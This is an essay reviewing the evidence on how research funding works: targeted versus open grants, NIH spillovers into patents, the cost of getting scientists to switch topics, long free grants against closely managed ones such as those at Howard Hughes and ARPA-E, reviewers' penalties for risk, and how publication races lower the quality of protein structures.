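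Papers by scientists who answered a request were slightly more likely to have an unexpected label than other papers, by about 3 to 5 percentage points after the team adjusted for the size of the grant, the number of labels it had, and the institute that paid. This small difference may come from the kinds of subject the NIH chooses for requests, but it doesn't support the idea that naming a problem stops people from finding other things. Grants for work on a disease produced slightly fewer surprises than other grants, as Bush would have predicted.

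You can't tell from a label whether the researchers were surprised, because someone may plan to study kidneys from the start and leave them out of the summary. Interviews help with this. In *Why researchers change direction*, Coburn describes what 21 biomedical scientists said about projects that ended up on a different topic. Almost all of them talked about lucky accidents, and several said the accident had begun as a failure. Others had switched because of a collaborator, and some malaria researchers had switched because their institutions put them to work on COVID.

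Funders also mattered, and not only through the topic of the grant. One scientist compared some funders to trains, which can only go where the track goes, and others to jeeps, which can explore. Researchers studying diseases of poor countries sometimes wanted to change course but could not, because the chemicals they needed were hard to get. Coburn concludes that a funder who wants to change the direction of research will probably have to do more than announce a topic, and suggests flexible grants and some tolerance of failure. The interviews covered only 21 people, so they can't show how common each reason is, but they do suggest that many of the changes Aslan and colleagues counted were real changes of plan.

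### Money for one disease, patents in another

A paper with an unexpected label may still not be useful to anyone in the other area. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) has the best evidence on how often spillovers reach companies.

They first had to account for the NIH spending more on promising subjects. If a subject has just become exciting, companies may be about to file more patents on it anyway. So they used the agency's funding rule, since an application just above an institute's cut-off is hardly better than one just below it. They took the 25 applications on either side of the cut-off. If luck alone decided which of these were funded, about half of a given field's applications in that range should be successful.

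Suppose that 20 applications on how cancer cells signal to each other fall close to the funding line. On average, 10 would be funded. If 13 are funded, the three extra grants are due to luck, and the team can check whether companies later file more patents in the area. The team did this for 14,085 combinations of a disease, a branch of science and a year. The lucky fields did not receive unusual amounts of money just before or after, as one would expect if the extra grants were random.

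An extra $10 million for a field led to 2.7 extra private patents, or about one for every two or three grants. Separate calculations gave 1.4 extra patents on the disease the money was meant for and 2.2 on other diseases, so the two don't add up to 2.7. All three estimates are uncertain, and the margin of error on the 2.7 runs from about zero to five.

Azoulay and colleagues conclude that more than half of the benefit goes to other diseases, but "about half" may be safer. When they used all the differences in funding instead of only those due to luck, they got 2.7 patents on the same disease and 2.3 on others. Either way, a large share of the benefit goes to other diseases. For example, the National Cancer Institute might pay for a study of how cells divide in frog embryos, and the results might matter just as much to someone trying to regrow damaged tissue.

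Spillovers of this size are a weaker argument against targeting than they seem, because the 2.2 patents on other diseases are spread over many of them. If there were 20 other diseases with equal shares, each would gain 0.11 of a patent from the $10 million, while the targeted disease gained 1.4. A patient group would then get about 13 times as many patents on its own disease by funding research on it as by funding research on another disease. The advantage would be smaller if the other disease were closely related, since related diseases share more than unrelated ones. But someone who cares about one disease still has good reason to fund research on it, even though more of the resulting patents are on other diseases.

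Spillovers matter more to how a funder judges its results. Anyone who looked only at the intended disease would have missed about half of the patents, just as they would have missed much of the benefit of the vascular grants behind Gleevec.

### The price of moving scientists

Funders achieve little by naming a topic if no scientist wants to work on it. Myers used the NIH's requests for applications to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to switch topics.

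He used a formula that the National Library of Medicine uses to suggest related articles to measure how close each request was to each scientist's earlier papers. Two texts score as similar if they often use the same terms, and rare terms count for more. He then looked at which scientists applied. There were more than 20 million possible pairings of a scientist with a request, and about 1 in 1,800 of them led to an application.

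Scientists' decisions to apply depended far more on how close a request was to their earlier work than on how much money it offered. In one version of his calculation, a request one standard deviation closer raised the chance of an application by about 16 in 10,000, while a standard deviation more money raised it by 2 to 4 in 10,000. Most of the effect of closeness came from the closest matches. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1 per cent for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

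Scientists needed about four times as much expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation further from their earlier work. Myers put this at an extra $1 million a year in a 2018 draft, whose summary the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted as *The elasticity of science*. A standard deviation is small enough that most people would consider two projects that far apart the same job. Myers gives the example of a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A very similar next project would be to test a dengue vaccine in monkeys, while a project one standard deviation further away would be to test a vaccine in monkeys against their version of HIV.

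Scientists have good reasons to stay with their current subject. A piece of laboratory equipment can cost more than $100,000 and may be useless for a different problem. Their knowledge is specialised too, and many like the subject they chose. They may also be right to worry about the quality of their work if they switch, since Hill, Yin and colleagues find that researchers' papers have less impact the further they move from their earlier work.

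Myers found that winners of a targeted NIH request got only about 8 to 22 per cent more money in their first year than winners of comparable open grants. That is a small difference given how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics. The likely explanation is that the NIH rarely pays anyone to make a large change, because a request mostly attracts the few scientists who were already working on similar topics.

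He also compared what the two kinds of grant produced, again using the cut-off to separate the effect of winning from the fact that better scientists win more often. In the 2018 draft, he concluded that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were about the same. The published abstract of *The Elasticity of Science* is more favorable to targeting, and concludes that more productive scientists may more than make up for the extra cost. According to Aslan and colleagues, the requested grants led to papers at three times the rate of the others. Winners on both routes published in journals of about the same standing, so the extra papers did not obviously mean lower quality.

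The applicants' records don't easily explain the threefold difference, because people on both routes had published about 17 papers each as first or last author before they applied. Perhaps a request matters more to the people who win it because it pays for work that the ordinary committees would have turned down. But these are counts of papers, and a funder who wants a treatment can't assume that three times as many papers will bring it closer.

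### Asking for a product

An NIH request names an area and lets scientists come up with the project. Other funders describe the thing they want to buy. The US Air Force did this in a programme that pays small companies to do research, where each conventional contest described a particular technology. In 2018 it also began running open contests, in which a company could propose anything it thought the Air Force might use.

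*Opening up Military Innovation*, a 2021 working paper by Howell, Rathje, Van Reenen and Wong, compared open and conventional contests. It used evaluators' scores to compare companies that narrowly won with companies that narrowly lost, separately for each type of contest. Companies that won an open contest became more likely to file patents, raise venture capital and sell to the military outside the programme. Winning a conventional contest had no clear effect on any of these, and mainly made a company more likely to win another award from the same programme.

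This is the strongest evidence that targeting can lower usefulness. The winners of open contests also sold more to the military, which matters because patents and venture capital measure commercial success, and the Air Force may need equipment that no private investor would fund. However, the open contests attracted younger firms with less history of defence work. Comparing firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost removes the differences between companies within a contest, but it can't show what the same young firms would have done with a conventional award.

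The NIH and Air Force results may differ because of how much each funder specified. A scientist who answers a request about emerging viruses still decides what to try, while a company that answers a call for a particular sensor has much less freedom. If the officials who wrote the call chose the wrong sensor, good work won't help. The Pentagon's 1960s study is consistent with this, since it found that some of the most productive programmes had combined specific goals with freedom over the approach. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because the funders also differ in other ways. For example, the NIH mostly funds universities, while the Air Force programme funds companies.

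A study of what defence agencies fund appears to contradict the Air Force result. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (Zhang and Evans, 2025) used language models to measure how surprising a paper is. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word in a text. A text has high "perplexity" if the model gave low probabilities to the words that actually come next. Zhang and Evans calculated this for the abstracts of about 1.8 million papers in the natural and social sciences, all of which appeared after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised them.

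Papers funded by three American defence agencies stood out as surprising: the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the Office of Naval Research. With each one-unit rise in a paper's perplexity on a log scale, the odds that one of these agencies had funded it at least doubled. The odds rose a little less for the National Science Foundation and fell by more than 40 per cent for the NIH. Zhang and Evans argue that the defence agencies have learned to recognise transformative work that ordinary funders overlook, and they see this as a reason for other countries and fields to set up agencies like DARPA.

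Some evidence supports the measure. Eleven scientists from different fields named papers they had found surprising or unsurprising, and the surprising ones had clearly higher perplexity. But a paper can also be surprising because it is wrong. On one of the models, papers that journals later retracted had an average perplexity of 12.0, compared with 9.2 for papers in general. Papers behind *Nature*'s list of ten people who shaped science in 2024 averaged 12.3, so perplexity barely distinguished them from the retracted papers.

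A more basic problem is that the comparison between funders, as Zhang and Evans describe it, doesn't adjust for differences between fields. The NIH funds medicine and biology, while the defence agencies fund much physics, mathematics and engineering. Many medical abstracts follow a set pattern of methods, patients and results, which makes them easy to predict however original the finding is. Some of the gap between DARPA and the NIH could therefore come from differences between physics and medicine.

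An agency can have a practical mission and still let researchers choose their questions, as the Office of Naval Research did with its physicists in the 1940s. So even if the defence agencies do fund more surprising work, that wouldn't show that targeted grants produce more original research. The Air Force's open contests also served a military purpose. Both findings are consistent with the view that a practical mission does little harm, and that the damage begins when the funder also tries to specify the answer.

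### When a target is worth its price

Judging by the NIH evidence, targeting does not make research noticeably less useful. Some of the benefits fall outside the target, but for most funders that is hardly a reason to avoid targeting. The cost of targeting is a more serious problem, and it depends on how many suitable people already work near the topic.

Suppose a foundation has $10 million for a neglected disease. If plenty of scientists work on something similar, it may only have to pay the extra 8 to 22 per cent that came with NIH requests. It then gets $8.2 million to $9.3 million worth of research at ordinary prices, so targeting is worthwhile if the disease is only slightly more important than whatever the scientists would have studied otherwise. But if the foundation has to attract scientists from one standard deviation away, at four times the price, it gets as little as $2.5 million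 worth of research, and the disease has to be up to four times as important. This is the worst case, because a laboratory with four times the money can usually do more research.

Most of the evidence behind these sums comes from one agency in one field, and a handful of economists produced much of it. Bhaven Sampat is an author of three of the NIH studies, and Azoulay and Li are each authors of two. None of these studies randomly assigned scientists to either a named topic or one of their own choice. Coburn proposes an experiment close to this, in which some researchers would get ordinary grants and others would be free to follow their results wherever they lead.

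The price of moving scientists to a new subject also applies only to people who already have a laboratory, a reputation and a subject they like. A student who has not yet chosen a subject has much less to give up. For a problem that hardly anyone works on, a funder may do better to train newcomers than to pay established scientists to switch, if it can wait for the newcomers to finish training.

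## Do long, free grants beat short, closely managed ones?

Whoever chooses the topic, a funder must decide how long to pay, how often to check on the work, and what to do if it goes badly. Bush thought basic research could not survive short grants and demands for immediate results. Economic theory gives one reason he might be right, and a laboratory experiment supports it. But the best-known evidence from working scientists is open to doubt, and at least one agency that manages its researchers closely seems to get good work from them.

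### When a new method is worth trying

Researchers often have to choose between exploration, trying an untested approach, and exploitation, using one already known to work. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models this choice for someone who works for two periods, each ending in success or failure. The old method's success rate is known, but the new one's is not. The new method looks worse at first, but a single success would make it look better than the old one.

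Suppose the old method succeeds half the time. The new one has a 30 per cent chance of being good, in which case it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Otherwise it succeeds 10 per cent of the time. The first attempt then succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. A success raises the chance that the method is good from 30 to 79 per cent, so the next attempt should succeed about 74 per cent of the time. After a failure, the researcher should go back to the old method.

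| Number of periods | Expected successes with the old method | Expected successes if the researcher tries the new method once and keeps it only if it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.08 |

On the first attempt with the new method, the researcher can expect 0.34 successes instead of 0.5, a loss of 0.16. In each later period the researcher can expect 0.58 instead of 0.5, so it takes two more periods to make up the loss. A researcher who could also drop the new method after a later failure would do slightly better, and would be just ahead after three periods.

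Manso gives a general condition for when exploration is worthwhile over two periods. If p is the old method's success rate, e is the new method's expected rate on the first try, and q is the new method's expected rate after one success, then e must be at least p / (1 + q − p). In the example this threshold is 0.40, so the new method's 0.34 is too low.

Trying a new method can be worthwhile even when time is short, if colleagues can use what one researcher discovers. Suppose two researchers work for two periods and only one tries the new method in the first. If it succeeds, both can use it in the second. Their expected total is 2.00 successes, the same as if both had kept to the old method. If one of three researchers tries it, the expected total is 3.08, compared with 3.00 for the old method. Manso makes the same point about teams. A funder who cares about what a whole field learns should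 therefore want more exploration than a researcher who cares only about their own results.

### How strict reviews change the choice

Now suppose the funder reviews the work after the first of four periods and stops paying anyone who failed. A researcher using the old method has a 50 per cent chance of surviving the review and can expect 1.25 successes in all. One using the new method has a 34 per cent chance and can expect 1.09. The review makes the old method the better choice for the researcher, even though the new method would produce more successes on average over four full periods, 2.08 compared with 2.00.

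Manso then asks how to pay someone to explore without seeing which method they use. His examples are mostly about companies and their managers, but a research funder faces a similar problem. The funder sees only successes and failures, and the researcher can also slack off.

The cheapest contract that gets someone to explore pays only for success in the second period, because the old method is more likely to succeed in the first. Under this contract, a person who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

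Manso shows that the best contract may even reward failure when exploration is what he calls "radical", as it is in the example. There, the new method fails early 66 per cent of the time and the old one 50 per cent, while two successes in a row are equally likely with either. An early failure is therefore better evidence than two successes that the researcher tried something new. But someone who does nothing will also fail, so the contract must also reward later success.

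The funder also has to commit to all this in advance. For exploitation, Manso finds that a series of short contracts works as well as a long one. For exploration, short contracts cost more, and in some cases no series of them will work.

The model gives less support for leaving researchers alone. Prompt feedback is essential for exploration, because people need to know whether to continue with the new method. The threat of dismissal discourages slacking but also makes the old method more attractive. Which effect is stronger depends on how much the person minds the effort of working on new ideas. Someone who enjoys new ideas is not very tempted to play safe, so the threat may just keep them working.

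### A lemonade stand

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested these ideas with a computer game at Harvard Business School. Each player ran a lemonade stand for 20 rounds and chose its location, the price and colour of the lemonade, and how much sugar and lemon to use. In a letter, the previous manager described a recipe that worked well in the business district and mentioned never having tried another location. The best location was the school, but players who moved there made more money only if they also changed the recipe and the price.

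Players were randomly assigned to different ways of earning money.

| What the player earned | Share who found the best location |
|---|---|
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 40% |
| A fixed wage | 60% |
| Half the profits from the last 10 rounds | 80% |
| Half the profits from the last 10 rounds, but the game ended after round 10 if early profits were low | 45% |
| The same, with a payment if the game ended early | 65% |

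Players who earned a share of all their profits mostly adjusted the old manager's recipe. In the first ten rounds they left the business district about half the time, compared with 82 per cent for players whose early profits didn't count towards their pay. Among those paid for every round, people who disliked risk were less likely to find the best strategy.

The fixed-wage group's terms were the closest to a grant with no conditions. These players lost nothing by failing, yet they did worse than those who had ten rounds that didn't count followed by ten that did. They were also less systematic, with only 55 per cent keeping careful notes of what they had tried, compared with 82 per cent of the other group. Players benefited both from not being judged early and from knowing that later results would count.

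The threat of an early end removed most of the benefit of the free rounds, and the payment restored about half of what was lost. Ederer and Manso point out that the threat's effect depends on how much they required players to earn. Players could earn enough to survive by staying in the business district, so the threat gave them a reason to stay there. If the requirement had been more than the old recipe could earn, players would have had to look for something better.

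Random assignment rules out a selection effect, but the game took about an hour, and its designers had made sure there was a better location to find. A scientist may spend ten years on a new approach that turns out not to work, perhaps while supporting a family. Researchers in Shanghai and Singapore have registered a repeat of the experiment, *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, which they planned to finish in April 2026.

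### The Howard Hughes investigators

The best-known study of real scientists compares two ways of funding biomedical research in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, appoints a small number of scientists for several years at a time and lets them change direction. The institute is fairly lenient at the first review, and it gives anyone it drops two more years of funding to wind down. Most other leading biomedical scientists depend on the NIH's standard grant, the R01, which pays for a proposed project and is much harder to renew.

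*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. The institute chooses people who are already very successful, so an ordinary sample of NIH scientists would have been a poor comparison.

Even the prize-winners were not similar enough to the scientists the institute appointed, so the team adjusted for the differences. They first estimated each scientist's chance of an appointment from factors such as career age, sex, past NIH funding and the number of highly cited papers from their own laboratory. They then gave more weight to prize-winners who resembled the appointees. The team also compared how each group's output changed over time, so that a constant difference in ability would not count as an effect of the appointment.

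After these adjustments, the institute's investigators published 39 per cent more papers than the prize-winners, and 96 per cent more papers in the top 1 per cent by citations. They also moved into new topics more often, and a wider range of journals cited their work. They had 35 per cent more flops, which the team defined as papers that were cited less than the scientist's own least-cited paper from before the appointment.

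Azoulay and colleagues treat the flops as a sign that the investigators were taking more risks. If the institute had done no more than pick brilliant people, we might expect more hits but not more flops. But total output rose by 39 per cent, about the same rate as flops, so on these figures a typical paper was no more likely to flop than before. The rise in hits is more striking, because it far exceeded the rise in output.

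José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, doubts that the adjustments were enough. The institute's investigators had 2.28 times as many top-1-per-cent papers as the prize-winners before their appointments, and 2.65 times as many by the end of their careers. Without any adjustment, that ratio grew by about 16 per cent, far less than the paper's estimate of 96 per cent. The paper's simpler before-and-after estimate was 43 per cent. Its authors acknowledged that the method behind the 96 per cent figure was more vulnerable to differences in how the two groups were already developing.

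Ricón's main objection is that the institute chooses scientists using information the study lacked. It interviews candidates and reads their plans, while the study had only their records, which explained about 16 per cent of the variation in who was appointed. He compares the problem to picking fund managers. A hundred managers may have equally good results over five years, some through skill and others through luck, but only the skilled ones will keep doing well. If the institute's judges can identify the better scientists in an interview, the people they choose will go on to outperform rivals with similar records, even if the appointment itself doesn't help them.

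Azoulay and colleagues had considered this possibility. They noted that the two groups were well matched beforehand on how new their topics were and how widely other fields cited them, and that similar people often judge both the prizes and the appointments. But they could not rule out that the judges were good at spotting scientists who were about to do something new.

Nintil also corrects the study's claim that a typical NIH R01 grant lasted only three years. Fewer than 10 per cent were that short, and five years is now normal. The three-year figure may have come from pooling grants as far back as 1960. The difference in grant length was therefore smaller than the paper implied, although the institute was still far more likely to renew its funding. Many of the institute's investigators also hold NIH grants, so they work under both systems.

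An appointment also brings roughly $1 million a year and a well-known name that attracts good students and readers. Any of these could explain part of the result. Both groups in the study worked in medicine and biology, and the study didn't compare scientists who cared about treatments with scientists who didn't. Even if the whole 96 per cent were real, it would show the value of an unusually generous appointment, not whether wanting to help patients makes research worse.

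### The same money in smaller grants

The NIH has a similar award, the Director's Pioneer Award, which pays a few scientists about $700,000 a year for five years based on their record and a short outline of their plans. In an evaluation that Nintil describes, 94 experts rated 1,923 papers by 35 scientists who won the award from 2004 to 2006 and by several comparison groups.

Overall, the Pioneers did about as well as Howard Hughes investigators. The award's finalists ranked next, followed by similar scientists with R01s and then randomly selected R01 holders. The finalists are the most useful comparison because they wanted the same award and nearly got it. But they had slightly weaker citation records than the winners to begin with, so selection could again explain some of the difference.

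This evaluation also found that the NIH could have funded about twice as many papers by spending the Pioneers' money on randomly chosen R01s, and that most of those random sets of R01s would have earned more citations in total. The Pioneers' advantage was in their most-cited papers. So whether the award looks like a good use of money depends on whether a few outstanding papers matter far more than a steady supply of decent ones. The evaluation did not calculate the number of outstanding papers per dollar, which is the figure a funder would most want.

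Of the applicants who were turned down, 80 per cent still did at least part of the research they had proposed, and 24 per cent did all of it. They used other grants or worked without funding. A long, free grant may therefore pay for some research that would have happened anyway.

The Pioneers did markedly more research of direct clinical relevance than the Howard Hughes investigators, and experts rated the Pioneers' papers almost as highly. This is some evidence that researchers with this much freedom don't turn away from practical work.

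### What happens at renewal

The Howard Hughes study compares two whole systems, so it can't show that NIH reviewers punish risk. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, tested whether they do by looking at which NIH grants were renewed. They studied 103,164 periods of funding between 1980 and 2015, about 45 per cent of which led to another.

They used each grant's papers to measure risk in four ways. A grant counted as risky if its papers ranged from very successful to barely cited, or if one of them scored highly on the disruption index. It also counted as risky if the scientist had moved away from their earlier topics, or was working on topics that others in the field were not studying. The team then compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth, after adjusting for the scientist's record, university, field and other characteristics.

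The riskiest grants were renewed less often on every measure of risk. The gap was 11.1 percentage points when risk was measured by disruption, 9.5 by mixed results, 6.9 by a change of topic and 4.0 by unusual topics. Scientists who had changed topic were less likely to get a renewal even if they had told the NIH about it in their original proposal. The gaps were generally larger for new investigators and smaller for members of the National Academy of Sciences.

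Some penalty for risk may be reasonable, since many risky projects are bad. To see whether the penalty was too large, Azoulay and Greenblatt looked at the grants that were renewed. If reviewers hold risky work to a higher standard, the risky grants that pass should do better than the safe ones. Patents cited papers from the riskier renewed grants more often, which suggests that reviewers rejected some risky work that was better than the safe work they accepted. But this advantage reversed for the measure based on mixed results once the team adjusted for how productive the grant had been.

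The newer summary of the paper defines risk as a choice that scientists make in advance, but the paper measures it from what they later published. A grant with one famous paper and three failures looks risky, and a reviewer who declines to renew it may be reacting to the failures rather than to a bold plan. That would still discourage exploration in the way Manso describes, because scientists would learn that early failures hurt their chances of renewal. Azoulay and Greenblatt also describe their results as correlations, since they couldn't see everything that affected a renewal, including whether the scientist had applied for one.

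Unlike grants for risky ideas, grants whose papers combined concepts that nobody had combined until recently were more likely to be renewed. This seems to conflict with *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025), a review of studies of funders in the United States and Europe. In most of those studies, novel proposals, or scientists with a history of novel work, had a lower chance of funding. One possible explanation is that reviewers at renewal can see that a new idea has already produced papers, while reviewers of a first proposal have to trust that it will.

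How reviewers reach a decision may matter more than their personal taste for risk. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. But after the panels met, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded than conventional ones with the same scores, against an average success rate of 21.4 per cent. This may be because panel members have to agree, so they settle on proposals nobody objects to.

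Scoring can have a similar effect. If one project has a 5 per cent chance of a result worth 100, and another is certain to produce a result worth 5, a reviewer who can give only one score for impact may rate them equally, and the funder will never learn that one of them could have been a breakthrough. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) find that scientists value disagreement among reviewers, and that those who know the subject best value it most. So panels may be choosing more cautiously than many of their members would alone.

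Longer grants don't necessarily lead scientists to take more risks. The European Research Council was set up in 2007 to fund research with high risks and high potential gains. According to Franzoni and Veugelers, its grants did not lead established scientists to do more novel work. Younger winners did more novel work than younger applicants who lost, but partly because the losers did less of it than before, apparently to prepare a safer application for the next round. So the grants helped younger winners partly by sparing them the need to do the same.

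### Managers who can stop a project

The defence agency DARPA funds research very differently. It pays several teams to try competing solutions to one problem and gives more money to those that reach agreed milestones. In 2009 the US Department of Energy began funding research on the same model through a new agency, the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E). Its programme directors usually serve for a few years. They choose a technical problem, pick the projects, agree milestones with each team and check progress regularly. They can change a project's plan, or end the project early if it isn't working.

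ARPA-E has a practical mission, short grants and frequent checks, which by Bush's reasoning should be bad for science. Anna Goldstein and Venkatesh Narayanamurti tested this in *Simultaneous Pursuit of Discovery and Invention in the US Department of Energy* (2018) by comparing the papers and patents from nearly 4,000 awards that different parts of the department made between 2009 and 2015. The odds that an award led to both a paper and a patent were at least five times as high at ARPA-E as for similar awards elsewhere in the department. ARPA-E's teams produced more inventions without producing less published science.

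This result favors close management, but the study has the same weakness as the Howard Hughes study. ARPA-E chose its own projects, and its directors may have been good at spotting teams that would both publish and patent. They also chose problems where an invention was achievable. The study can't separate the effect of milestones from the effects of the people, the topics and the money. It also covered only the first few years of results, and a paper plus a patent is a modest achievement compared with a breakthrough.

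A later study by Goldstein, Claudia Doblinger and colleagues (2020) followed companies for longer. It looked at 25 clean-energy start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010. These start-ups patented more than both rejected applicants and other comparable clean-energy firms. They also did better in business than the rejected applicants, but not clearly better than the other firms. The agency seems to have either helped companies invent or chosen inventive ones. Neither was enough to get their products to market, which can take far more money than a research grant provides.

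### How close management can leave room for exploration

Manso's model assumes that the funder can't see what the researcher is trying, and much of the case for tolerating failure depends on this assumption. A programme director who visits the laboratory and understands the work can see whether a team failed with a bold approach or did very little, and can protect only the first kind of team. NIH panels mostly judge a written application, so they have less information for telling the two apart.

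The effect of threatening to end a project early also depends on the target. Players in the lemonade game could meet the profit target by staying where they were, so the threat kept them there. A director who asks for a battery far cheaper than any existing design sets a target that no safe project can meet. The project may still end if it misses the target, but playing safe won't prevent that. An NIH scientist who needs several solid papers before the next renewal is more like the lemonade players.

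Stopping projects early works best when the early results are informative. Suppose a director funds ten teams with different untested approaches, each with the same 30 per cent chance of being good as in the earlier example. On average, three will be good. If the director keeps only the teams that succeed on the first try, 2.7 of the good approaches survive on average, along with 0.7 of the poor ones. The director saves the cost of more than six projects and loses very little. But if a good approach needs years to show results and passes an early test only half the time, the same rule eliminates half of the good approaches.

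Paying in stages suits projects that can start small and have quick tests or clear milestones. Franzoni and Veugelers think it is rare among science funders because such projects are the exception in the natural sciences, where much research needs expensive equipment before anyone can learn anything. A battery chemist can often find out within months that a material doesn't hold a charge, but Hegemann could not have given a manager useful milestones for finding out how algae see.

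Even when the tests are good, the threat of losing funding early may change what researchers propose. On Nintil, Ricón discusses a mathematical model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues, in which the best way to get breakthroughs is to fund many projects and quickly stop the unpromising ones. He objects that the model takes the set of proposals as given. If scientists expect a quick review, they won't propose ideas that take a long time to show promise, and the funder will unknowingly choose from a safer set of proposals.

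Much therefore depends on what happens to people when their project ends. In the lemonade game, a payment to players whose game ended early raised the share who found the best location from 45 to 65 per cent. The Howard Hughes institute's two years of wind-down money serves the same purpose. A professor with a permanent salary can lose an ARPA-E project and move on to the next idea, while a start-up with no other income may have to close. A scientist whose salary comes from grants is in a similar position to the start-up. Franzoni and Veugelers warn that risky research is especially dangerous for such scientists when budgets are shrinking.

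Programme managers also have to be willing to use the freedom a funder gives them. From 1990 to 2006 the NSF let its programme directors award small exploratory grants without outside review. An evaluation found the grants very successful at producing transformative research, but the directors routinely spent only a small part of the money available for them.

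## Does chasing important problems lead to hurried or inexpert work?

Scientists tend to credit a discovery to whoever publishes it first, so they race to solve the problems that everyone considers important, even when they have long grants. Those problems also attract people from other fields who have little relevant experience. There is good evidence that racing makes research less careful, and that scientists' papers do worse when they move far from their usual subject. But racing comes from competition for credit, and it seems to do less harm to groups that have a mission and little interest in being first.

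### Why rivals make people stop early

In *Race to the Bottom*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) model two scientists who have the same idea. Each decides how much to invest in starting the project, for example by collecting preliminary results. Anyone who succeeds then decides how long to work before publishing. More time makes the work better, but whoever publishes first gets more credit, and neither scientist knows how far the other has got.

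An important project offers more credit, so both researchers invest more in starting it. Each then has more reason to fear that the other is working on it too, so both publish sooner. In this model, the most important problems therefore get the most hurried research.

A simplified case, which isn't Hill and Stein's own, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the quality of a project after m years of work is 1 − e^(−m), so it rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1. Rivals finish first at a rate of r per year, which means the chance that nobody has beaten you after m years is e^(−rm). The loser gets nothing. Your expected credit is then the quality of the work times the chance of still being first:

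(1 − e^(−m)) × e^(−rm)

This is highest when m = ln((1 + r)/r), which gives a quality of 1/(1 + r). If r is 0.2, a rival has about an 18 per cent chance of beating you in the first year, and the best time to publish is after about 21 months, at a quality of 0.83. If r is 1, that chance is 63 per cent, and the best time is after about eight months, at a quality of 0.50.

The problem's importance doesn't appear in the formula. If a discovery were worth ten times as much credit, the expected credit would be ten times higher at every stopping time, so the best time to stop would stay the same. Importance makes the work worse only by attracting rivals, as it does in Hill and Stein's full model.

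### A test with protein structures

Hill and Stein tested the model on structural biologists, who determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Most of them grow crystals of a protein, fire X-rays at the crystals, and work out an arrangement of atoms that fits the resulting pattern. Journals require them to deposit this structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive records when each team collected its data and when it deposited its structure, so it is possible to see when two teams were working on the same protein at the same time. Hill and Stein studied 20,434 proteins whose structures were new to the archive.

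They needed a score for each protein's potential that didn't depend on how well the project turned out, so they predicted how often other papers would cite the structure in its first three years. They used only what scientists could know in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and how many papers had already discussed the protein. The score is rough, since it explained only about 18 per cent of the variation in actual citations.

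The archive has unusually good measures of how carefully people did the work. Hill and Stein combined three of them: how much detail the X-ray data showed, how well the model fitted the tenth of the data that the scientists had set aside as a check, and how many parts of the protein's chain were bent at implausible angles. An unimportant protein can score as well as an important one on these measures, and scientists can't inflate them because the archive calculates or checks them itself.

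They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th, leaving out structures from the mission-driven groups described below. High-potential proteins were 60 per cent more likely to be the subject of a late-stage race (about 10 per cent compared with 6 per cent). Teams finished high-potential projects more than two months sooner than low-potential ones, which typically took about 1.8 years. The high-potential structures were also about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, roughly enough to move a structure from the middle of the range into the bottom quarter.

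The gap in quality doesn't seem to arise just because careless scientists prefer important proteins. When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, the high-potential ones were still about half a standard deviation worse, although the difference in speed was no longer clear. The difficulty of working on important proteins also seems to explain little of the gap, since adjusting for the size of the protein, which strongly predicts quality, reduced it by only about a tenth.

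Potential in this study means expected citations, which is different from usefulness outside science. Another test, which compares human proteins with those of other species, is closer to practical impact. The proteins are often very similar, but scientists may want the human structures more because of possible medical uses. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race. Hill and Stein estimate that this much extra competition shortened the work by about two months and lowered its quality by 0.2 standard deviations. The estimate assumes that the structures of human proteins differ in quality only because of competition. Nobody can fully check this, and human proteins were slightly less complex than the others. So a practical use can make research less careful by attracting rivals.

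### A mission without a race

About a fifth of the structures came from structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aimed to cover as many kinds of protein shape as possible and make later discoveries easier. These groups had much less interest in being first, and only 19 per cent of their structures ever appeared in a journal, compared with 83 per cent of everyone else's.

Structural-genomics groups and ordinary laboratories did work of about the same quality on low-potential proteins. From the 10th to the 90th percentile of potential, quality fell by about 0.65 standard deviations in ordinary laboratories and by about 0.26 in structural-genomics groups. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, about 0.4 standard deviations, to competition. They consider this a cautious estimate because the structural-genomics groups may also have cared a little about being first. Some of the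 remaining drop could also come from important proteins being harder in ways that size doesn't capture.

The structural-genomics groups spent slightly longer on important proteins than on others, while ordinary laboratories spent less time on them. The groups were still more than a year faster on average, partly because they usually deposited a structure without writing a paper about it. A team can therefore work quickly without cutting corners. If it wants others to have its results, it can save time on publication instead of on the experiment, which a team that fears losing credit may rush.

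This comparison is the best evidence here against the idea that having a mission causes careless work. It is imperfect because scientists weren't assigned to the groups at random, and the groups mostly worked on smaller and less studied proteins. Their mission was also to help other scientists rather than to cure a particular disease. But the groups had a goal set by others and a duty to be useful, and their work on important proteins was better than that of laboratories competing for publications.

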